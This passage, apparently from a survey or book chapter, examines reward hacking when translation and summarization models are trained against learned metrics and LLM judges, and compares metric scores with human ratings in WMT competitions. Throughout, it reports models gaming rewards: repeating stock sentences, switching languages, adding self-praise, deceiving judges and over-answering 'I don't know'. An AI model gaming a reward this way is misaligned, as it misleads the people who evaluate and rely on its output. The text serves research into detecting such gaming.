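| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% |

The two models that had stopped translating had the largest gains in BLEURT. The English-to-Chinese model gained the most, so a team that reported only BLEURT would have presented it as the best result.

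BARTScore was a worse reward, cutting BLEU by at least 98% in all six translation directions except Finnish to English. For German to English, the trained model's most common output was the word "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. One such string appeared 141 times, and another with a different number of repetitions appeared 137 times.

The researchers propose a different cause for each metric. For BLEURT, they point to the data. The German training data contained many hotel reviews that made much the same points, so the translation model could easily produce such sentences. BLEURT was also trained partly on translation data, which may be why it doesn't penalize them. For BARTScore, they suspect the design, because the metric rewards probable text and simple repetition is easy for a model to generate. When they instead used a version of BARTScore based on the probability of the reference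 given the translation as the reward, the model learned endings that it could attach to a correct translation without lowering the score.

The hotel reviews explain how the model came across the sentence better than they explain why BLEURT scores it 0.87 when the reference is "123." Testing whether the reviews cause the high score would require retraining BLEURT without them.

Training on COMET, UniTE or BERTScore did not cause a collapse in any translation direction. Training on COMET mostly raised UniTE scores, and vice versa, but BLEU fell in all six directions, by 3% to 15% with COMET and by 6% to 39% with UniTE. The researchers think the models had moved toward translations with the right meaning in different words, and they consider these metrics more robust.

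That may be right, but nobody rated the translations, and two metrics with the same underlying language model may well overrate the same text. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a defect that all the metrics share. Training on BERTScore also left little time for problems to develop, since the score peaked within 300 steps in every translation direction, while BLEURT was still rising after 5,000 steps for English to German.

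Newer metrics have failed in other ways. When *Mending the Holes* used MetricX as the only reward, the share of translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. The average score on a multilingual version of BLEU fell from 15.73 to 1.47 for translations from seven representative languages.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to translate an English sentence about safety in gymnastics into Chinese. MetricX scores range from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). A Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. A Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry scored −2.05, the best of the faulty versions shown. In an early experiment with a much smaller model, every output contained the translation twice. The researchers believe this triggered MetricX's reference-based mode, which treated the second copy as a reference that the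 first copy matched.

### Where wrongly high rewards come from

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) identify three ways a learned reward can come to overrate bad text. They tested each one on Sudoku and on real writing tasks. In the Sudoku task, a model saw the first part of a completed grid and had to write the remaining numbers. The reward was a neural network's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid. A program could check every answer, so the true quality was known exactly.

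| Source of the error | Flaw in the network's training data | Accuracy on held-out data | Valid grids during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled examples | 500 invalid grids, all ending in 7, have the label "valid" | 99.3% | Under 15% |
| A natural correlation | Nearly all invalid grids repeat a number in the last nine places | 99.9% | About 7% |
| Missing kinds of text | Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | Under 10% |

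In the first experiment, only 500 of the million examples (0.05%) were mislabeled grids. The reward rose above 0.8, and about 85% of the generated grids ended in 7, although only 0.1% of the correct answers do. Ordinary next-number training on the same flawed examples still produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

The 99.3% accuracy did not reveal the problem because the held-out data had the same mislabeling. A test set of 50,000 grids would contain about 25 invalid ones ending in 7, all labeled "valid," so the network would be scored as correct for calling them valid. In a separate check, the network accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers gave it.

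In the second experiment, the labels were right but the data made the task too easy. An invalid grid chosen at random almost always repeats a number near the end, so a network can score 99.9% by checking for repetition and little else. The generator learned to avoid repetition. Of its grids without a repeat, 92.8% were still wrong, and their average reward was 0.983.

Pang and colleagues saw the same problem in Chinese-to-English translation. They trained a network on expert markings of translation errors to predict whether each token was correct. Experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of errors, presumably because there is little to get wrong in an ellipsis. After reinforcement learning with this network as the reward, more than three-quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis, and BLEU never rose above 21.0, compared with 23.1 before. In another run the model favored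 "conduct," producing phrases such as "conduct the evidence," and in a third it favored "in accordance with." Pang and colleagues suspect that if these tokens were banned, the model would find others, perhaps less obvious ones.

The third experiment concerns text that is missing from the rating data, a problem known as covariate shift. The network was trained only on grids ending in 1. It wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 of 1,000 with other endings. Held-out data from the same source also contains only grids ending in 1, so testing on it cannot reveal the errors on other endings.

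Pang and colleagues found two examples in real tasks. In one, they rewarded a summarizer for being faithful to its source articles, as scored by a network whose training data contained no summary shorter than seven tokens. More than 90% of the resulting summaries had at most two tokens, so they could hardly contradict the source.

The other example also uses BLEURT, in a small version, as the reward for German-to-English translation. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's rating data were highly repetitive, meaning more than 40% of their three-word sequences were repeats. On long sentences, highly repetitive outputs had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for outputs with little repetition. During training, the long translations became more repetitive while BLEURT scores rose, even with a strong KL penalty.

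BLEURT had seemed safe in the six-metric study for some directions, including German to English. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they used different versions of BLEURT and different data. The six-metric study also reported averages over whole test sets, which could easily hide damage to a few long sentences.

### Do LLM judges escape?

LLM judges also favor some text for reasons unrelated to quality. They may still be harder to exploit than a metric trained on a few hundred thousand ratings, because a general-purpose language model is trained on far more kinds of text and a developer can instruct it to ignore particular features. For example, an LLM judge would probably give a hotel review a low score as a translation of "123."

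In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then asked each model to compare its own summaries with those of the other models and of human writers. All three tended to favor their own. These preferences can't all be accurate. For example, if one judge prefers its own summaries to a rival's 70% of the time, and the rival prefers its own 60% of the time, the two figures total more than 100%, so at least one of the judges is biased.

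GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own work, the models' preference for it grew in proportion to how well they recognized it. The researchers take this as support for recognition causing the preference, though they note that the correlation can't prove it. Swapping the order of the two summaries being compared reversed the verdict in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2.

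Later work questions how much of this is favoritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model should prefer its own answers to a weak model's, so a high rate of self-preference can be correct. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that judges generally prefer text written by language models, with no detectable extra preference for text from their own model. Some of the 2024 results fit this, since all three judges favored their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human.

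For circular evaluation, a bias shared across models would be a worse problem than a judge's bias toward its own output. A team can deal with a judge's self-bias by using another company's model, but that won't help if the other model scores the same kind of writing highly.

A judge's preferences can also reach a system through its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had a large "teacher" model write 30,000 answers and trained a smaller "student" model to imitate them. They repeated this with a second teacher, then had both teachers judge the two students against each other. Their leakage score is

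$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{11} - \bar{W}_1}{\bar{W}_1} + \frac{W_{22} - \bar{W}_2}{\bar{W}_2}\right)$$

where $W_{11}$ is the first student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and $\bar{W}_1$ is the average of its win rates under the two judges. The second fraction does the same for the other student. If each student won 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, the score would be 20%.

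With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the teachers, Li and colleagues varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers to different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
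| Same company, older series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The effect depends on the pair of teachers and on the training method. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was close to zero (−0.1% for one student and 1.7% for another). When the student learned from the teacher's comparisons between answers, which is closer to how a judge supplies a reward, the score was only 5.2%.

The judges were not much better than chance at recognizing their students' answers, but a small classifier told the students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried traces of the teachers. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%.

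The leakage score shows that two judges disagree in a suspicious pattern, but not which one is wrong. Li and colleagues therefore also used comparisons that people had labeled. On these, GPT-4 wrongly chose answers from its student models 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them.

LLM judges are also known to favor longer answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of self-preference, lists this bias alongside a bias toward answers in a particular position. In the Maryland experiment, GPT-4 gave its highest ratings to the 710-word answers that people liked least.

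### LLM judges as rewards

These biases distort a single evaluation a little. Several studies from 2026 looked at what happens when a model trains against them.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge to see the damage they caused. The reward was an LLM judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model in two areas, general instructions and health questions.

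In six of the eight cases, the model learned to produce the feature that triggered the bonus, and the reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, and it began early when the feature tended to occur in good answers anyway, because training then reinforced both together. In the other two cases, the model seldom or never produced the feature in the first place, which is probably why it did not learn to exploit the bonus.

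On a health benchmark, the model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the ordinary score alone. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with an LLM judge, was much less sensitive. The model that learned self-praise from general instructions scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without the planted bias, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge has a similar bias.

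In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges of several sizes to imitate a much larger model, without planting any bias. They then used these judges as rewards and had the larger model grade the results. Every model trained against judges that scored without reasoning first ended in severe reward hacking. Larger judges only delayed it, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. The largest of these judges had agreed closely with the larger model on ordinary answers, so the finding repeats the Sudoku result with language models. Models trained against judges that did reason first also earned high marks from other LLM judges, but with answers that deceived them.

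A judge may fail even when it is given the correct answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small judge compared solutions to school mathematics problems with the true answers. The judge's scores rose sharply during training, but accuracy on the test problems peaked early.

It might be possible to predict which flaw a model will exploit first. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), it is the flaw with the highest product of how often the starting model produces it and how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does not help predict it. That product, $P(k)\,\varepsilon(k)$, is one term in the sum at the start of this section.

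In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which of a judge's errors spread to new questions. They trained models to answer factual questions or admit ignorance. The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know".

When a judge wrongly accepted a particular answer, the model mostly memorized it for that one question, and about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. When a judge was wrong about a whole kind of question, the effect spread much further. In one case, the 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former countries that the model had answered correctly, and a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model replied "I don't know" to 98% of new questions about former capitals it had previously known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. It still answered questions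 about present-day capitals. When the researchers prevented it from writing "I don't know," it answered correctly for 94% of the capitals it had refused.

Here the judge underrated good answers, so "I don't know" received a higher reward than answering. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because all five made the same error. The result suggests why a metric's average accuracy poorly predicts whether it is safe to use as a reward. A model has to learn random errors one at a time, but it can exploit a consistent error everywhere with a single rule.

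### Signs of gaming in the outputs

Repetition is the easiest sign to check for. A team can count how often each output occurs and compare the counts with those for the human references for the same inputs. In the BLEURT experiment, one sentence accounted for 689 of the 3,003 outputs, while the references were all different. Counting whole outputs would miss the translations with ellipses, so a team can also look for words and phrases that have become much more common since training began. Average length is also worth tracking, since in the MetricX experiment it fell from 83 tokens to 40, while the references averaged 62.

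Another sign is output that has little to do with the input. A team can test for this by pairing each output with the reference for a different sentence and rerunning the metric. Scores should drop sharply, but for BLEURT's hotel review they would barely change. With reference-free metrics, the team can shuffle the inputs instead. A language-identification program can catch translations that are in the wrong language but may be otherwise accurate.

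Finally, the metric used as the reward may rise while the other metrics fall. This clearly happened with BLEURT in English to German, but smaller disagreements are hard to interpret. Training on COMET lowered BLEU by up to 15%, perhaps only because the wording had changed. An unusually large gain in the reward metric is also suspicious. BLEURT rose by 15% and 29% in the two language directions where translation had collapsed, and by at most 2.2% in the other four.

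None of these checks replaces reading the outputs, which Pang and colleagues recommend for any system trained on a learned reward. Even a careful reader could miss the lost answers about capitals, because Yue and Vance's model gave no strange answers. Its accuracy and overall rate of "I don't know" also looked normal compared with models trained by an equally strict grader without the judge's uncertainty. Yue and Vance found the loss only when they counted refusals separately for each kind of question.

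## How far do scores and human judgement part?

Reading a system's outputs can show that it exploits a metric, but measuring how inaccurate the score is requires human ratings. Researchers have compared human ratings with metric scores since 2016, first for single systems and later for whole competitions. The gap has ranged from almost nothing to nearly the full rating scale.

### Early comparisons with human raters

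An early example is *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), in which Wu, Schuster and colleagues trained a translation model on next-word prediction and then used reinforcement learning to raise GLEU, a variant of BLEU that works better on single sentences. For English to French, the BLEU score of their combined models rose from 40.35 to 41.16. People then rated 500 translations on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average went from 4.46 to 4.44.

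Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons: the sample was small, the gain in BLEU was too slight for raters to notice, or BLEU doesn't match what people value. Their figures for an older system, which scored 37.0 in BLEU and 3.87 with the raters, allow a rough check of the second reason. A difference of 3.35 BLEU points went with a difference of 0.59 points in human rating. At that rate, a further 0.81 BLEU points would raise the human rating by about 0.14 points, which a test on 500 sentences could plausibly miss. The result is therefore weak evidence that the gain in BLEU brought no improvement people would notice, and it doesn't support the claim that quality improved.

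Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) found a much clearer conflict in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They trained three versions of a news summarization model: one with next-word prediction, one with ROUGE-L as the reward, and one with a weighted sum of the two. Five people rated 100 summaries from each version on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
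|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores was the least readable by a wide margin. Its summaries tended to end in short, broken-off sentences, which can still contain words that match the reference summary.

But the third row supports using metric rewards. The combined model beat ordinary training on both ROUGE and the human ratings, although its lead in the human ratings is small enough to be due to chance. Next-word prediction presumably kept the sentences fluent while the reward improved the choice of content. A KL penalty similarly keeps the model close to ordinary text.

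In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI tested how far a score can be optimized before people stop seeing improvement. They generated many summaries of each Reddit post, kept the one that scored highest, and had people compare it with an ordinary summary. They varied the number of candidates and scored them with either ROUGE or reward models trained on human comparisons. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

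ROUGE was a poor guide to human judgement. It agreed with the raters about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained with human feedback. The learned reward had limits too. As Stiennon and colleagues trained longer against one of their reward models, people at first liked the summaries more, then less, while the predicted preference kept rising, so that higher rewards eventually went with worse summaries.

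### Measuring the turning point

Finding such a turning point with human raters is expensive because every point on the curve needs new ratings. Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard and used to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimized a chatbot against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

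They measured the amount of optimization by how far the policy had moved from its starting point:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

The KL divergence inside the root is the average, over texts the new policy writes, of the log of how much more likely each text has become. The gold score, measured as a gain over the starting model, followed one curve when they kept the best of $n$ answers and another when they used reinforcement learning:

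$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

To find the peak for reinforcement learning, we set the slope of the second curve to zero:

$$\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

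With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, $d^*$ is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.48, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20. The gain in gold score there is 4.48 × (0.5 − 0.2 × 1.5) ≈ 0.90. If training continues, the gain falls to about 0.40 at a KL divergence of 100 and reaches zero at about 148, even though the proxy's score can rise throughout.

A developer needs gold scores to fit the curve, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can't be worked out from the proxy's score. With real users, the gold scores have to come from human ratings.

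Larger proxies and more labels raised the peak gold score in these experiments. A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at the same distance (KL divergence) from the starting model, but it did not improve the gold score at that distance, so its effect was much like stopping training early. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a developer can't assume that a KL limit that is safe for one method is safe for the other.

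The experiment's main weakness is the gold model. Unlike human ratings, its scores never contradict one another, and it is the same kind of network as the proxies. If the gold model and the proxies all overrate long answers, the experiment counts the extra length as quality. The curves measure the gap between proxy and gold scores, which may be smaller than the gap between either score and human judgement.

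Later work extended the result and limited it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality when a chatbot is trained directly on preference data, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. Quality often began to drop before training had gone through the data once. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that if a reward occasionally makes enormous errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the starting model and becoming no better. Keeping a policy close to the starting model therefore doesn't guarantee safety with such rewards, and the smooth curves apply only to rewards without such errors.

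### A competition ranked by metrics

In laboratory experiments, researchers can optimize a reward as far as they like. WMT's yearly translation competition gives a better idea of what happens when companies try to build good systems, because its organizers collect both metric scores and human ratings for the same outputs.

In the WMT24 general translation task, Unbabel's Tower-v2, a model with 70 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs. Human raters placed it among the winners in eight, one fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, think the likely reason for the difference is that Unbabel had used COMET for MBR decoding and the organizers had used COMET for the ranking. The metric exaggerated the system's lead, but the human results show that the system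 was still very good.

A larger test the next year included 60 systems. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, clearly won the automatic ranking. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) announces first place in 30 of 31 language pairs, which refers to the automatic ranking.

Tencent used metrics at nearly every stage of building its Hunyuan-MT models. It filtered translated text for pre-training with reference-free metrics such as CometKiwi. It filtered the 3 million sentence pairs for the next stage with CometKiwi and GEMBA, a set of instructions that turns a language model into a judge of translations. Then it applied GRPO with a reward made of four parts:

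- the score from XCOMET-XXL, a large learned metric
- a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3, with instructions adapted from GEMBA
- the share of specialist terms and other key words that match the reference
- a penalty for repetition

Tencent added the last part because its models tended to repeat themselves late in training, and it feared this could make training collapse. The BLEURT and BARTScore experiments also produced repetition, so the reward was probably already overrating some bad text by then. Tencent also trained a second model, Chimera, to merge six candidate translations into one, again using XCOMET-XXL and DeepSeek-V3 as rewards.

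### How AutoRank works

The organizers combined five metrics into a single number, AutoRank. They knew that some entrants had optimized for metrics, and *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* gives this as a reason for using several. For each metric, they averaged a system's scores over the test set and put the result on a common scale:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{\text{best} - \text{25th percentile}}$$

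where $x$ is the system's average and the other three values come from all the systems for that language pair. Using the 25th percentile instead of the lowest score stops one terrible system from squeezing all the others together. They then averaged the five values of $z$ with equal weights and stretched the result so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets $N$, the number of systems.

None of the five metrics is identical to a Hunyuan-MT reward, but four have a close relative somewhere in its training.

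| Metric in AutoRank | Related part of Hunyuan-MT's training |
|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | XCOMET-XXL as a reward |
| GEMBA with GPT-4.1 as judge | GEMBA-style instructions with DeepSeek-V3 as a reward |
| GEMBA with Command A as judge | The same |
| CometKiwi-XL | An earlier CometKiwi as a data filter |
| MetricX-24 | None reported |

The two GEMBA judges did not strongly favor Hunyuan, although this table might lead one to expect it. For English to Czech, GPT-4.1 gave Hunyuan 89.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.5, while Command A scored the two almost equally (83.7 and 83.8). Hunyuan ranked first because of the three learned metrics. It led by 0.639 to 0.574 on XCOMET-XL and by −5.5 to −6.2 on MetricX, although Tencent reports no use of MetricX. Its lead on MetricX could mean that MetricX makes some of the same errors as XCOMET, or that the translations were good. Human raters gave Gemini 88.7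 and Hunyuan 87.1, so both may be partly true.

### What the human raters found

For most language pairs, the raters marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports these scores for Hunyuan and for the best machine system in each pair. The ranks include human translation as an entrant, and a range means the differences within it are not statistically significant.

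| Language pair | Hunyuan, human score | Best machine system, human score | Hunyuan, human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English to Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| English to Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| English to Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Czech to German | 87.2 | 90.7 | 4–7 |
| English to Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| English to Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
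| English to Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 94.9 | 19 |

Hunyuan came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair in the table except Bhojpuri. Human judges ranked it joint first in only two of the 16 pairs they evaluated, Italian and Korean. The organizers say its training rewards may explain the discrepancy, and they report similar drops for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or to choose outputs.

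Among the well-supported languages, English to Japanese shows the disagreement between scores and human judgement most clearly. AutoRank's ranking of the 18 rated machine systems partly matched the human ranking, with a rank correlation of about 0.63, but it was least reliable at the top. AutoRank placed Hunyuan first and In2x second, while human scores placed them seventh and twelfth.

The median gap between Hunyuan and the best machine system was about 3.4 points over the 14 pairs with scores out of 100, which is small for a model of its size. Hunyuan was the best system in WMT's "constrained" category in ten pairs. Systems in this category must have at most 20 billion parameters and publicly available weights. Hunyuan also scored higher than GPT-4.1 in six of the 15 pairs where people rated both.

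A closer look at Serbian supports this. One translation researcher re-annotated 40 documents, comparing eight machine systems with a human translation. Of the 15 translated passages with no errors, Gemini wrote seven, Hunyuan five and the human translators three.

So training on metrics did not ruin Hunyuan, and it may have helped a great deal. We can't tell how much from the competition, because nobody entered the same model without reinforcement learning. Command A, a large model from Cohere, allows something closer to a before-and-after comparison. The organizers ran it with ordinary instructions, and a team entered CommandA-WMT, a version with extra preference training and MBR decoding.

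| Language pair | AutoRank, before → after (lower is better) | Human score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

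AutoRank shows a large improvement in every row. Human ratings improved in four rows, fell slightly in one and fell drastically in another. The size of the AutoRank gain doesn't predict the human result, since Egyptian Arabic and Ukrainian had similar gains but different human results.

The human scores also contain errors. For English to Japanese, two annotators' scores for the same translations had an average correlation of only 0.28, and a single person rated all the Czech-to-German translations. The 1.2-point difference in that row may mean little. However, the ranges in the first table allow for some of this noise, and careless annotation can't easily explain a six-point gap averaged over hundreds of ratings.

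### The case of Egyptian Arabic

Hunyuan scored 3.2 for Egyptian Arabic, against 77.0 for GPT-4.1. This gap probably has a cause other than metric gaming, though it looks like the most dramatic example of it in the competition. Kocmi and colleagues point out that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and official documents, instead of the Egyptian dialect the task required.

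Hunyuan was not the only system to score this low. Nine systems scored below 4, including a commercial online translator and Aya Expanse 8B, a general-purpose model prompted by the organizers. A system can make the mistake of translating into Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic even without reinforcement learning, because far more text is written in the standard variety. Tencent also lists "Arabic" as a supported language without specifying a variety. Many Egyptians could read these translations easily, so a score near zero presumably means that the annotators treated the wrong variety as a failed task.

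AutoRank's formula, applied to the published scores for this pair, shows which metrics missed the problem:

| Metric | Hunyuan | GPT-4.1 | Hunyuan's lead on AutoRank's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.534 | +0.94 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.265 | +0.73 |
| MetricX-24 | −5.7 | −7.8 | +0.50 |
| GEMBA with Command A | 76.3 | 78.4 | −0.10 |
| GEMBA with GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.1 | −0.32 |

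All three learned metrics scored Hunyuan above GPT-4.1. CometKiwi uses no reference translation, so its input doesn't specify which variety of Arabic is wanted. XCOMET and MetricX compared the outputs with a human translation into Egyptian Arabic and still scored the wrong variety higher. The two LLM judges, whose instructions name the target language, both scored GPT-4.1 higher. The GPT-4.1 judge was rating its own model's output, so its larger margin may be partly self-preference, but that doesn't explain Command A's result. Because all five had equal weight, the three learned metrics easily outweighed the two judges.

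This is a blind spot in the metrics. Nothing published shows that training made Hunyuan exploit it, but optimising for the metrics could still do so. In this pair, CommandA-WMT had a better AutoRank than Command A but less than half its human score. MBR decoding is one possible reason. It picks the candidate translation closest to the others, so if most candidates are in standard Arabic, the chosen one will be too.

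For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two lowest-resource languages, the organizers distrusted the learned metrics and used only chrF++, which is unrelated to Hunyuan's two quality rewards. In Bhojpuri, Hunyuan ranked 21st of 35 systems on chrF++ and last among the systems that people rated. In Maasai, it ranked first on chrF++, but people scored it at 4.8 out of 100, and even the best system, Gemini, scored only 9.8. Hunyuan's first place in Maasai can't come from training on a relative of the evaluation metric, and it isn't evidence of quality, because every system's translations were unusable.

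### WMT26

In 2025, the organizers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would judge. They could have people evaluate about 18 systems per language pair, so they took the eight best constrained systems by AutoRank and filled the remaining places in AutoRank order. For any system left out, the automatic rank became the official result. A system optimized to exploit the metrics could therefore take a place from a better one, and there would be no human scores for the excluded system to reveal the error.

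WMT changed this for 2026. People would judge every main entry except broken outliers, though the organizers reserved the right to drop the weakest unconstrained systems if too many teams entered. Kocmi (2026) promised participants "no downsampling using automatic metrics" in the announcement *WMT26 General MT shared task*. To keep the cost down, WMT planned to collect fewer ratings for a system as it became clearer that the system was weak. The organizers still recommended Hunyuan to new entrants as a model to build on and published a tutorial.

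The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the resulting paper as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale." The released data contain about 102,000 annotations of 48 systems. Kanojia and colleagues found in these data that human translation came first overall, whether they averaged over passages or documents.

They had a particular interest in the result, because they had entered their substitute references as a competitor. Their final selector relied mainly on MetricX, so the human ratings showed how well MetricX had chosen among the models' translations:

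| Source of the selected translation | Average MetricX error, all its translations (lower is better) | Human score, selected translations only |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |

TranslateGemma, a translation model from Google, scored best of the seven sources on MetricX, but people scored its selected translations about 25 points below those from GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Differences between the documents do not explain this gap. On the passages where the selector had kept an open translation model's version, the six strongest entrants scored 14 to 17 points higher than the selection. Where it had kept GPT-5.5 or Gemini, the selection was within about two points of all six.

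Circularity is an obvious possible explanation. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues, 2026) lists a reference-free version of MetricX among the rewards Google used to train TranslateGemma with reinforcement learning. But circularity can't be the whole explanation, because people rated HY-MT1.5 just as poorly, and Tencent trained that model on an LLM judge's rubric scores.

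Part of the gap comes from selection. The winning HY-MT1.5 translations had an average MetricX error of 2.60, far better than the model's usual 5.40, so they were probably the ones MetricX overrated most. The human scores in the table therefore don't show how good the two models are in normal use. The task also changed in ways that MetricX could not detect. Raters judged transcribed speech against the original video, and on spoken documents the deficit grew to about 24 points. They also counted failures to follow style or formatting instructions as errors, while TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 had run with their own fixed prompts.

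The same data show that an evaluation can become circular when a system being evaluated has written some of the references. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of the substitute references used by Kanojia and colleagues. It came first when they scored all the systems by chrF against those references, but human raters ranked it eighth. The overall ranking was still good, since on passages that also had a human reference, chrF rankings agreed with the human ranking about equally well with either kind of reference (0.83 and 0.82).

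### Do learned metrics still agree with people?

WMT also tests the metrics themselves. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its newest translation models, reproduces the 2026 results for eight language pairs. The figures below measure how closely the confidence that one system is better than another, based on each metric's scores, matches the confidence based on human ratings. A perfect score is 1.

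| Metric | Agreement with people on systems |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.924 |
| chrF | 0.890 |
| BLEU (multilingual version) | 0.885 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.862 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi, 2022 version | 0.724 |

*Navigating the Metrics Maze* found in 2024 that CometKiwi's scores matched human judgements more often than any other metric's, and that BLEU did much worse. In 2026 the order is reversed. XCOMET-XXL, which Tencent used as a reward in 2025, is worse at identifying the best system than a count of matching characters.

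Developers may have made these metrics less reliable by optimizing for them. That would fit the pattern, since hardly anyone trains on chrF and many teams train or select with the COMET family. But the test also moved from sentences to whole documents with videos and instructions, which the older learned metrics were not built for, and the top systems are now closer in quality. The published figures are not enough to separate these causes. *North Small Translate* (2026), from Cohere's translation team, also reports that XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and it uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge instead.

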